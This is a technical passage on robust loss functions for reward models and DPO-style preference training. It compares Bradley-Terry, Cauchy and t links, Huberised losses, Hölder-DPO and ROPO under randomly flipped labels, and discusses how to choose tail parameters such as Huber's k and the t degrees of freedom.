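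The margins aren't known, which makes the problem worse. If every response appears in only one pair, as is common in preference data, a flexible reward model can reproduce any set of probabilities with any link by changing the margins. A 95% chance corresponds to a margin of 2.9 under Bradley-Terry and 6.3 under the Cauchy link, and both fit any set of labels equally well.

The link starts to matter when responses appear in several pairs, because the margins then have to add up. Say that people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The chance that they prefer A to C is

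- 95.4% with normal noise
- 94.1% under Bradley-Terry
- 88.9% under the Cauchy link.

Changing the scale of the noise doesn't alter these predictions. Telling the last two apart would take roughly a hundred independent comparisons of this kind. Pairs taken from one person's ranking aren't independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has automatically ranked A above C.

In a linear model the features impose similar restrictions, and ν can then be estimated with enough data. Krueger and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices among four options with ν = 2, and their 95% interval contained the true value. But they gave the model the correct features, and the simulated noise followed a t distribution. *Flexible generalized t-link models for binary response data* reaches a less favourable conclusion about the ordinary t link. It proposes a generalised version whose shape parameter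 is much easier to identify than ν is when the scale is fixed.

Even a precise estimate of ν wouldn't show that the noise has t tails, because a small ν can have much the same effect as random flips. The chance that a label contradicts the true margin is as follows.

| True margin | Cauchy link | Bradley-Terry with 5% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
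| 9 | 3.5% | 5.0% |

Up to a margin of 6, the two columns are so close that a reward model fitted to randomly flipped labels could easily end up with a ν near 1. At a margin of 9, telling them apart would take about 700 labels. But a label that contradicts a margin of 6 produces a gradient about four times as large under the Cauchy link as under the flip likelihood, and at a margin of 9 it is about fifty times as large. A developer who picks the loss by how well it fits the labels may therefore have little evidence about the size of this gradient, which matters most when a label is wrong.

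## Whether limiting the pull of a flipped label is enough

The Bradley-Terry loss limits the pull of a flipped label to 1, no matter how strongly the model's scores contradict it. Supporters of redescending losses argue that the pull must also fade as the contradiction grows. Their main theoretical evidence is a theorem that random flips can make any convex loss fail. The theorem doesn't cover losses whose pull fades, because they can't be convex. But it concerns linear models, and the data it uses can also make the Cauchy link fail, even though that link's pull fades. In this worst case, a linear model can withstand the flips only if the loss is bounded.

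### Four pairs that defeat every convex loss

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. The vote is linear and has no constant term, so the result also applies to a reward model that is linear in features of the response. The result covers convex losses that never increase as the margin grows, have a continuous slope that is negative at zero margin, and approach zero at large margins. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions.

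Suppose a reward model scores responses using only their accuracy and length, and the dataset has four preference pairs. For each pair, the table gives the features of the better response minus those of the other, where g is a small positive number.

| Pair | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin pair | 1 | 0 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | g | −g |
| Puller | g | 5g |

A reward that counts only accuracy ranks all four pairs correctly, and without flips, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss also ranks them correctly. If 20% of the labels on every pair are flipped and g = 1/24, the loss is lowest with a weight of 1.60 on accuracy and 3.16 on length. The model then gives the better response in each penalizer pair a 48.4% chance of winning, so it ranks two of the four pairs wrongly.

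The large-margin pair causes the problem by limiting the accuracy weight. Its loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the model predicts 80% agreement, and a much larger accuracy weight would greatly increase the loss on its flipped labels. But an accuracy weight of 1.60 adds only 0.07 to the margins of the other pairs, which would also fit best at 1.39. Length can increase the puller's margin with less added loss on other pairs, because it raises that margin five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's.

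Long and Servedio prove that for any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 50%, some value of g produces this failure. Lower flip rates need a smaller g. With 5% flips and g = 1/24, the model still gets the penalizers right, but only barely, at 50.4%. Neither stopping training early nor capping the size of the weights in advance prevents the failure.

Long and Servedio also ran a larger experiment with 4,000 examples, 21 binary features and 10% of labels flipped. A majority vote of the features would have matched every unflipped label. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, whose pull grows exponentially, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose pull is constant at all negative margins. Limiting the pull therefore helped only a little. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports that a non-convex method was much more robust than AdaBoost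 and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's problem.

### Where to put the clip

Developers often clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient that exceeds a set length, to keep training stable. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, asked whether this also protects against wrong labels. For a linear model trained on one example at a time, with features of equal length, clipping amounts to using a Huberised logistic loss. With a cap c between 0 and 1, this loss is

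−cm − log(1 − c) − c·log(c/(1 − c)) if m ≤ −log(c/(1 − c))

log(1 + e^(−m)) otherwise

Under the Huberised loss, a label's pull is the smaller of σ(−m) and c, where m is the margin and c is the cap. R3M, which adds a penalised shift to each margin, minimises exactly this loss, with λ = c, once every shift takes its best value. The loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it. Menon and colleagues conclude in their Proposition 4 that for any cap, there is a perfectly separable dataset on which the best linear model does no better than random guessing once labels flip at random. If the cap is below ½, the margins no longer determine valid probabilities, so clipping can at most halve the pull of a strongly contradicted label.

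Their remedy is to clip one step earlier. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log u, where u = σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the label. The slope of −log u has size 1/u, which grows without limit as u approaches zero. The partially Huberised loss caps this slope at τ and leaves the logistic curve as it is:

−τσ(m) + log τ + 1 if σ(m) ≤ 1/τ

−log σ(m) otherwise

When the model strongly contradicts a label, the pull is τσ(m)σ(−m), which fades exponentially, and the loss levels off at log τ + 1.

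Menon and colleagues' Proposition 7 limits the damage from random flips. If φ is the loss and R its average on clean labels, flipping labels with probability ε changes the average to

(1 − 2ε)R + ε · average of [φ(m) + φ(−m)]

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the second term grows with the size of the margins, so flipped labels penalise confident predictions. For the partially Huberised loss, this term is bounded, and with τ = 2 the expression in brackets stays between 1.39 and 1.69. By Proposition 7, it follows that the best model for clean labels has a loss on flipped labels within a constant of the lowest possible.

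The same formula also guarantees that, with 20% of labels flipped and τ = 2, the model that minimizes the loss on these noisy labels has a clean loss at most 0.10 above the minimum. A misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so if a linear model can rank every pair correctly, the fitted model misranks at most 15% of them. With τ = 10, this limit rises to 92%, which is too weak to be useful.

The next table compares five losses on the four pairs with 20% flips. It shows the fitted σ(m) for the better response in a penalizer pair, which should be above 50%.

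| Loss | g = 1/24 | g = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 48% | 47% |
| Huberised, c = 0.5 | 48% | 46% |
| Cauchy link | 70% | 47% |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| Bradley-Terry with 20% flips | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

The Cauchy link fails at the smaller g even though a flipped label's pull fades as its margin becomes more negative. Giving the three small pairs comfortable margins through accuracy requires an accuracy weight of order 1/g, which gives the flipped labels on the large-margin pair margins of about −1/g. Their loss under the Cauchy link grows only like log(1/g), but for a small enough g this still outweighs the benefit to the other pairs. The partially Huberised loss and the loss from the flip likelihood both have an upper limit, so a flipped label's loss can't keep growing as g shrinks.

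Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiments. For the simulation based on Long and Servedio's data, the original researchers told them that the published settings were wrong. The cap had been about 0.26, not 1, and τ about 1.37, not 2. A cap of 1 would have left the logistic loss unchanged. With 20% of labels flipped, the partially Huberised loss classified everything correctly in all 500 runs, while the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance. With the original 45% flipped, Mizrahi and colleagues could not match the published results.

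The mismatch may arise because choosing τ amounts to assuming a maximum flip rate. At large margins, correct labels push the margin up with a total force of (1 − ε)σ(−m), and flipped labels push it down with a total force of ετσ(m)σ(−m). The upward force stays larger as the margin grows only if ε is below 1/(1 + τ), which is 42% for τ = 1.37.

### What changes in a large network

The theorem assumes random flips and a linear model. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, kept the data and the convex losses but changed the model. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers learned the correct predictions, while linear models failed when g was small. Long and Servedio explain that a linear model must choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, but a flexible model can give every pair the same modest margin, so that all errors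 have the same small loss. In the example, a flexible reward model could give all four pairs a margin of 1.39 if it can distinguish the responses.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for DPO in *ROPO*. If the model can represent any set of preferences, random flips at a rate under 50% move DPO's best prediction closer to one half but not past it, so the ranking doesn't change.

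The worst case is therefore most relevant to a reward model with a linear layer on fixed features, and even there it requires an unlucky arrangement of features. In the linear simulations described earlier, random flips mostly shrank the margins and only slightly changed the direction of the parameters. Menon and colleagues also expect Huberised losses to do better in practice than Proposition 4 suggests, because real data may be more favourable and models are often nonlinear.

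Wrong labels can still harm large networks, probably because the networks memorise them. In Liang and colleagues' tests on summaries with 20% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate with Mistral 7B fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. Long and Servedio's theorem concerns the best fit to the whole noisy distribution, so it does not describe this failure.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared losses by training a 50-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, after changing some labels to random other classes. Cross-entropy is the multi-class version of the logistic loss. The linear loss is −σ(m) for two classes, and partial Huberisation approaches it as τ falls to 1. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

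| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean labels | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8 | 67.8 | 75.4 | 45.8 |
| Cross-entropy, clipped gradients | 89.3 | 78.7 | 23.5 | 16.2 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 94.8 | 87.8 | – | – |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | – | – | 60.6 | 43.1 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 50 | – | – | 75.4 | 49.1 |
| Linear | 94.1 | 86.0 | 13.7 | 5.9 |

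A fading pull can help a deep network a great deal, but the benefit depends heavily on the task and on τ. On CIFAR-10, a fading pull recovered most of the lost accuracy, and plain clipping recovered some of it. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, the best setting of τ gained only 3.3 points, and τ = 10 did worse than cross-entropy even on noisy labels. On MNIST with 60% wrong labels, cross-entropy reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 91.1% in the original paper.

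### Hölder-DPO and its claim to be first

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies the redescending property to DPO. Suppose a flipped label marks the better response as worse. The paper's definition requires the pair's influence on the parameters to approach zero as the model's implicit reward for the better response goes to infinity and the margin therefore goes to minus infinity.

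They conclude that none of five existing methods satisfies this definition. For DPO, cDPO and rDPO, the pull approaches a positive constant. IPO is a variant that uses squared error to move each margin towards a fixed target, and its pull has no limit. The fifth method is Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

Their own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the measure of fit behind DPO with the density power divergence, a robust alternative from 1998. The influence of a flipped pair then has an extra factor σ(m)^γ, so the pull is proportional to

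σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)

A larger γ makes the pull fade faster, and γ = 0 gives DPO. The loss used in training is

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ)

and its pull is γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γσ(−m)². With the default γ = 2, this peaks at a margin of exactly zero and is down to 3% of the peak at −3. The proof of the redescending property also assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, which limits the leverage of any one pair in advance.

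The verdict on Dr. DPO appears to be wrong. Its loss is

−β′ · log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

where β′ is a setting that controls how much it trusts surprising labels. Differentiating this shows that the pull of each pair is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m), which fades to zero. It is the same expression as in Hölder-DPO's influence function, with γ = 1/β′. The fading depends on the average, however. If a training batch contains only one pair, the logarithm and the power cancel and Dr. DPO becomes plain DPO. Wu and colleagues describe their method as preparing for the worst case, but the formula gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits well.

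Several older likelihoods redescend, including Copas's flip likelihood from 1988, the random-answer model of Christiano, Leike and colleagues from 2017, and the t link, although Fujisawa and colleagues call Hölder-DPO the first alignment loss with a provable redescending property. Among general classification losses, Menon and colleagues list the bounded Savage loss of 2009 and the generalised cross-entropy of 2018, besides their own. The pull of generalised cross-entropy is σ(m)^α · σ(−m), with α between 0 and 1, which again has the same form. Hölder-DPO is new in using the Hölder divergence in DPO and in providing a formula for estimating the share of bad labels.

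### Does Hölder-DPO find the flips?

In the most controlled experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews. They took the true reward from a sentiment classifier and flipped up to 40% of the labels on 10,000 clear-cut pairs. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate.

The next table gives their results for different values of γ at 40% flips. Precision is the share of flagged labels that really are flipped. The last column is the share of flipped labels that are flagged. It equals the precision times the estimated flip rate, divided by the true flip rate, because the method flags as many labels as it estimates to be flipped.

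| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Share of flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

The default γ = 2 misses almost half of the flips. The best setting is γ = 6, but a developer who didn't know the true flip rate could not tell from the estimates which one to trust. The reward hardly changes between γ = 2 and γ = 8, so the choice of γ matters more for finding flips than for training the model.

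They also trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the win rates were as follows.

| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two methods in which a flipped label's pull fades performed best, but an advantage of about five points over DPO is modest when two in five labels are wrong.

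On Anthropic's HH data without added flips, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were bad. This figure should not be read as a flip rate. The estimate simplifies to

1 − (average of σ(m)) · (average of σ(m)^γ) / (average of σ(m)^(1+γ))

where the averages are over the recorded labels. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 1 and flipped ones a probability of 0, the formula returns the true flip rate. But imagine that every pair is a hard choice on which people split 80 to 20, with no recording errors at all. A perfectly calibrated model gives 80% of the labels a probability of 0.8 and the rest a probability of 0.2. With γ = 2, the formula then reports 14% contamination.

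The method's theory excludes this case by assuming that a good model gives flipped labels a negligible probability and that clean labels score high. Real preference data contain many near-ties, so genuine disagreement probably accounts for part of the 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues' inspection of the flagged pairs supports this. Many had prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses provided the information anyway, so neither was clearly the right choice.

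### Letting go only part of the way

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, reduces the pull of a contradicted label but never to zero. Its weight is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + ασ(m))

where α is at least 1 and controls how strongly the method discounts surprising labels. As the margin falls, the weight drops towards 4α/(1 + α)², which is about one quarter for the α = 14 they use. The corresponding loss is a mixture of the DPO loss and σ(−m), the linear loss plus a constant.

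Liang and colleagues don't use the linear term alone because, with a flexible model, the prediction that minimizes it is 100% for whichever response more than half of people prefer, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split would look the same. The DPO term keeps predictions softer, which they suggest may protect minority views. But it also makes the loss keep growing as the margin falls, so a small enough g in Long and Servedio's example would defeat ROPO's loss too.

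The table compares the pulls.

| Margin | Bradley-Terry | Huberised, c = 0.5 | Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | ROPO, α = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.00004 |

ROPO adds two steps to the loss. After a round of training, it discards the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. It then samples new responses to the prompts from those pairs and adds pairs in which the original response beats the new one. Liang and colleagues tested the steps separately with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4 to compare the outputs with those of an older OpenAI model.

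| Win rate (%) | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The loss accounts for 3.7 of the 5.0 points gained at 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO. That comparison is less reliable because they took DPO's 90.6% from an existing model instead of training their own. For summaries, the full method beat DPO by 16 points without added flips, so resistance to added flips doesn't explain all of its advantage.

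Winsorized DPO (wDPO), a method from March 2026, is named after winsorizing, in which statisticians replace extreme values with a cut-off value. Winsorizing a label's pull caps it, as the Huberised loss does, but winsorizing the loss itself makes the loss flat beyond the cut-off, so labels there have no pull.

### The case for keeping the pull

Defenders of capped losses point out that a fading loss, like t errors for ratings, also gives little weight to correct labels that the model predicts badly. Suppose the model gives a correct label a negative margin, and training raises that margin at a rate equal to the label's pull. The table shows how long the margin takes to reach zero.

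| Loss | Starting margin −3 | Starting margin −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Huberised, c = 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | 4.4 | 43 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 50 | 14,000 |

The losses have different scales, so comparing the two columns matters more than comparing the rows. When the initial error doubles, the time grows by a factor of less than 2 under Bradley-Terry and almost 280 under Hölder-DPO. In practice, a model that is wrong by a margin of 6 would never learn from that label under Hölder-DPO unless other pairs corrected it. ROPO's minimum weight largely avoids this problem.

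DPO starts with every margin at zero, so a correctly labeled pair begins with a substantial pull under all five losses. Its margin falls to −3 only if other pairs push it there. This can happen when a common pattern, such as a preference for confident answers, is right for most pairs and wrong for a few. Those few pairs are hard but correctly labeled, and the model needs them to learn the exception. A fading loss weakens their pull just as it does for flipped labels. Because such a loss isn't convex, training can settle on a stable solution that gets these pairs wrong, even with a linear model.

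The image experiments support the concern about hard examples. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the linear loss reached only 13.7% accuracy. Menon and colleagues attribute such failures to a gradient that doesn't give extra weight to poorly predicted examples. The network initially gives the right class a probability of around 1%, where a fading loss has very little gradient. A reward model initially gives the preferred response a probability of 50%, so it should suffer less from this problem.

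A developer can also use a fading loss to find suspicious labels and an ordinary loss to train the final model. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs that Hölder-DPO had flagged in the HH data and trained again. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both had higher GPT-4 win rates than Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that simpler methods learn more effectively once few bad labels remain. In Cao and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, Hölder-DPO did slightly worse on Llama 3 8B than no correction, which also gives little reason to keep the fading loss for the final training.

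## How to choose the tail parameter

The tail parameter is the threshold k in Huber loss and the degrees of freedom ν in the t model. A rough guess about the share of bad ratings is enough to set k, and a wrong guess does little harm. A developer can estimate ν from the data, but this works well only when there are many observations per parameter. Both methods need changes before they can be used for a neural reward model, which usually has more parameters than labels.

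### What k assumes about bad ratings

The equation from Huber's worst-case argument, 2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε), gives the threshold k for an assumed contamination rate ε. At k = 1.345, the normal density φ(k) is 0.161 and the tail probability Φ(−k) is 0.089. The left side is 0.240 − 0.179 = 0.061, so ε is about 6%. The table gives other values. Efficiency is the variance of least squares divided by that of the Huber estimate when all the noise is normal. The last column is the highest variance that symmetric bad errors can cause, relative to least squares on clean data.

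| Assumed share of bad ratings | k | Efficiency on clean data | Worst-case variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 99% | 1.07 |
| 6% | 1.345 | 95% | 1.29 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 92% | 1.49 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 88% | 2.05 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 86% | 2.40 |

The conventional k = 1.345 comes from the third column, and *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) credits the 95% figure to Huber. This convention fixes the efficiency lost on clean data without using an estimate of how much of the data is bad, but it is equivalent to assuming that about 6% is.

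Guessing the wrong fraction of bad ratings when choosing k does little harm. If a developer uses k = 1.345 and 25% of the ratings are bad, the worst-case variance is 2.60, compared with 2.40 for the best k. If the developer chooses k for 25% and only 5% are bad, it is 1.33 instead of 1.26. A bad estimate of the noise scale s can do more harm, because the threshold is k times s. If 5% of errors have ten times the normal spread and the developer uses the ordinary standard deviation for s, the threshold becomes 2.4 times too high and the worst-case variance rises from 1.26 to 1.65.

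The data can also choose k. Wang and Wang, in *Robust Regression with Data Driven Tuning Parameter*, provide software for a method from 2007 that works as follows:

1. Fit the model with a fixed k and divide the residuals by a robust scale.
2. For each candidate k, estimate the variance of the Huber estimate as n·Σψ(rᵢ)² divided by the square of the number of residuals within ±k.
3. Refit with the k that gives the lowest estimated variance.

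Rounded ratings can lead this method to a poor choice of k. In the earlier example of nine ratings with one typo, the median is 3 and three of the ratings are exactly 3. If the residuals are measured from the median, the estimated variance for a small k is 6k², so the method picks the smallest candidate k. The method also compares only variance, so it doesn't account for the bias that one-sided errors cause.

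Adaptive Huber regression, which lets the threshold grow with the data, needs a tuning rule of its own. *Robust Inference via Multiplier Bootstrap* (2019) starts from the ideal threshold τ = σ√(n/(d + t)), where d is the number of features and t sets the confidence level, and looks for a τ that matches the residuals. In effect, it solves

average of min(r²/τ², 1) = (d + t)/n

with r here in the units of the ratings. Each clipped rating adds 1/n to the left side, so the rule can clip at most about d + t ratings. With 10,000 ratings, five features and t = 9, that is 14. If 500 of the ratings are typing errors, nearly all of them keep the full pull they would have under least squares.

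Cross-validation is another way to choose the threshold. *Data-Adaptive Huber Regression* reports that it is too slow when a problem needs many thresholds, such as one for every entry of a large covariance matrix. A reward model needs only one threshold, but each value tried requires training the model again.

### Fixing or estimating ν

A t model that has a fixed ν and estimates its scale can resist distant outliers only if they make up less than 1/(ν + 1) of the data. A developer who expects 10% of the data to be such outliers therefore needs a ν below 9, and one who expects 25% needs a ν below 3.

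Lange, Little and Taylor advised estimating ν in large samples and fixing it in small ones, according to Ng and colleagues. *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* compares the two options for a single value estimated from 25 observations. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate over 400 simulated samples.

| Noise | ν = 5 | ν = 1 | ν estimated | Median estimate of ν |
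|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.213 | 0.259 | 0.209 | 695 (the upper limit) |
| Cauchy | 0.383 | 0.280 | 0.289 | 1.1 |
| Normal, a tenth with nine times the noise | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 1.7 |
| Skewed | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.476 | 2.6 |

A badly chosen ν increases the variance more than a badly chosen k. Fixing ν at 1 under normal noise raised the variance by 60% compared with the plain average, and fixing it at 5 under Cauchy noise raised the variance by 87% compared with ν = 1. Estimating ν gave a variance within 7% of the best method's in both cases.

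The same work nevertheless proves that estimating ν gives up part of the model's robustness. For a distant observation, the slope of the log-likelihood in ν contains the term

−½ log(1 + r²/ν)

When ν is estimated along with s, a single outlier can pull both estimates arbitrarily far if it is distant enough. If the noise is symmetric, the outlier's influence on the estimated value stays bounded. But unless the noise follows a t distribution, its effect on the variance of that estimate is unbounded, which makes standard errors unreliable. Fixing ν removes all of these problems.

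The practical harm is small for symmetric noise because the logarithm grows slowly. With ν = 4, moving an outlier from 10 to 1,000 noise scales away makes the term only 3.8 times as large. Skewed noise is the exception in the table, where estimating ν was worse than fixing it at either value. The third row also shows that the estimate shouldn't be taken to describe the good data. Nine-tenths of the observations in that row came from one normal distribution, which would call for a very large ν, but the median estimate was 1.7.

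### A likelihood with no maximum

Fernández and Steel found in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models* that the t likelihood has no maximum when ν is unknown, so searching for one is pointless.

The reason is that a linear model with p coefficients can usually pass exactly through p observations. Take such a fit and let the noise scale s shrink towards zero. The density of each fitted observation grows like 1/s, and the density of each of the other n − p observations falls like s^ν, just as it does for a distant outlier. The likelihood is therefore proportional to

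s^(ν(n − p) − p)

and grows without limit if

ν < p/(n − p)

With 300 observations and 80 coefficients, this happens at any ν below 0.36. For a reward model that fits a linear layer on 4,096 features to 8,000 ratings, the threshold is 1.05, so even Cauchy errors (ν fixed at 1) would fail. The usual fix is to accept a sensible local maximum or set a lower limit on ν, but that limit has to rise with the number of parameters.

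Rounding makes the problem worse, because one prediction can match many ratings exactly. Fernández and Steel warn that coarse data can also rule out Bayesian inference. They propose treating each observation as a range, so that a rating of 4 would stand for any opinion between 3.5 and 4.5. The likelihood is then a product of probabilities, so it can't exceed 1.

As ν grows, the t likelihood levels off at the likelihood for normal errors, so a flat prior over all positive values of ν leaves infinite posterior mass in the upper tail. Fonseca, Ferreira and Migon (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis for the Student-t regression model*, point out that an improper prior may not give a valid posterior, while a proper one may dominate the result. To avoid both problems, they derived two Jeffreys priors, which are based on the Fisher information. *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear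 regression model under Jeffreys priors* (2013) showed that one of them does not give a proper posterior. The other, which treats the coefficients as independent of s and ν, does if there are more observations than coefficients. He, Sun and He (2021), in *Objective Bayesian Analysis for the Student-t Linear Regression*, later derived a wider set of priors and checked that each gives a proper posterior.

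Fonseca and colleagues also have a test for whether the likelihood rises towards ν = ∞. With residuals z from an ordinary normal fit, scaled to have a mean square of 1, it does so if

average of z⁴ < 3

The left side is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The nine ratings without the typo have a kurtosis of 1.8, so making the tails slightly heavier than normal can't raise the likelihood. Changing one rating from 1 to 10 raises the kurtosis to 5.4.

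### Ng and colleagues' comparison

In 2026, Ng and colleagues compared several ways of estimating ν, then tested the resulting t models against Huber regression. Their preferred method is the adjusted profile likelihood, an idea that Cox and Reid introduced in 1987. For each ν, let ℓ(ν) be the log-likelihood with the best coefficients and scale for that ν. Let J(ν) be the matrix that describes how sharply the log-likelihood curves around them. The method maximises

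ℓ(ν) − ½ log |J(ν)|

The second term corrects for estimating the coefficients and the scale from the same data. It also removes the problem that Fernández and Steel found, at least when the model can match only p observations exactly. As s shrinks, the log-likelihood gains at most p·log(1/s), while the correction subtracts about (p + 1)·log(1/s).

The first experiment had 300 observations and a true ν of 2. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated ν over 500 simulations, along with the value of ν below which the ordinary likelihood is unbounded.

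| Predictors | Maximum likelihood | Adjusted profile likelihood | No limit below ν = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 1.45 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

With 80 predictors, the average maximum likelihood estimate of ν was 0.32, below the limit of 0.36. Ng and colleagues attribute such results to numerical instability, but they probably occur because the likelihood has no maximum. Bayesian estimates with the surviving Jeffreys prior failed in the same way. The methods hardly differed with more data, but when the true ν was 10, the typical error was still about 1.5 with 4,500 observations.

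Some tests of the coefficients used the predictors from the stack loss data, a classic set of 21 measurements from an industrial process, with simulated responses. Larger versions added simulated rows and predictors. Other tests used fully simulated data, in some cases with a share of the responses replaced by equal numbers of 5s and −5s. The table compares the t model, with ν estimated from the adjusted profile likelihood, against Huber regression.

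| Observations | Coefficients | Errors | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 | t with ν = 2 | Huber, slightly |
| 210 | 40 or 80 | t with ν = 2 | t model, slightly |
| 210 | 120 | t with ν = 2 | Huber |
| 20 or 500 | 4 | t with ν = 2 | t model, slightly |
| 100 | 50 | t with ν = 2 | Huber |
| 300 | 80 | normal, 10% set to ±5 | t model |
| 300 | 80 | normal, 20% or 30% set to ±5 | Huber |

In the last two rows, Huber regression used the data-driven k from 2007, which was not always an improvement. When 10–30% of the errors came from a normal distribution with three times the spread, the t model beat Huber regression with this k. With 80 predictors, the t model only matched Huber regression with the best fixed k. The t model also beat the data-driven version when all the errors were normal.

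Huber regression did clearly better in two situations, one of which was when there were no more than two observations per coefficient. Ng and colleagues explain that a model with so many coefficients can fit extreme values, which makes the residuals look less heavy-tailed than the true errors. Accordingly, the best fixed ν was 3 or 4 with 40 or 80 predictors and 7 with 120, although the true value was always 2.

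The other was heavy two-point contamination, and the kurtosis test shows why. With 30% of the responses at ±5, the errors have a variance of 0.7 + 0.3 × 25 = 8.2 and an average fourth power of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 625 = 189.6, so their kurtosis is 189.6/8.2² = 2.8. Because this is below 3, the likelihood rises as the model approaches normal errors. Many moderate errors on both sides can therefore raise the estimate of ν to infinity, although a few extreme ones lower it. Ratings are vulnerable to this failure because their scale is bounded. Careless annotators who mark 1 or 10 at random produce much the same pattern.

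The optimisation could also fail. With 300 observations, the software stopped with an error in at most two of 500 runs. With 100 observations, it failed in 3.4% of runs with 40 predictors and 66.8% with 60. The search was over 1/ν and sometimes stepped just below zero, where the likelihood isn't defined, so better software could prevent many of these crashes. Some runs that finished were also unreliable. With 40 predictors, 26% of the finished runs gave an adjusted estimate of ν above 10 when the true value was 2.

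For ratings fitted with a linear model, the t model with an estimated ν is a reasonable choice when there are at least three observations per parameter and few moderate outliers. Otherwise, Huber loss with a fixed k is safer and simpler.

### Networks that can fit their outliers

A network with more parameters than ratings can match every rating exactly, including typing errors. As the residuals approach zero, so does s, and the likelihood grows without bound for any ν, and even for normal errors. The data-driven choice of k also fails because it relies on the same residuals. Briegel and Tresp estimated ν successfully in neural networks, but their networks had only six or seven hidden units.

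*Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator* (2023) proposes choosing the Huber threshold with the lowest estimated error on new data. The estimate uses only the training data and works even when the number of parameters is a fixed share of the number of observations. The simulations used 4,000 observations and 1,200 parameters. The method could suit a linear layer on fixed features, but it requires fewer parameters than observations and no penalty on the coefficients. This is a drawback when data are scarce, because Huber regression then needs a tuned penalty.

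Another option is to let the network learn the shape of the loss. *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2017) does this for image tasks with a loss that covers both of the classic remedies. It has a shape parameter α, and for a residual r it is

(|α − 2|/α) · ((r²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1)

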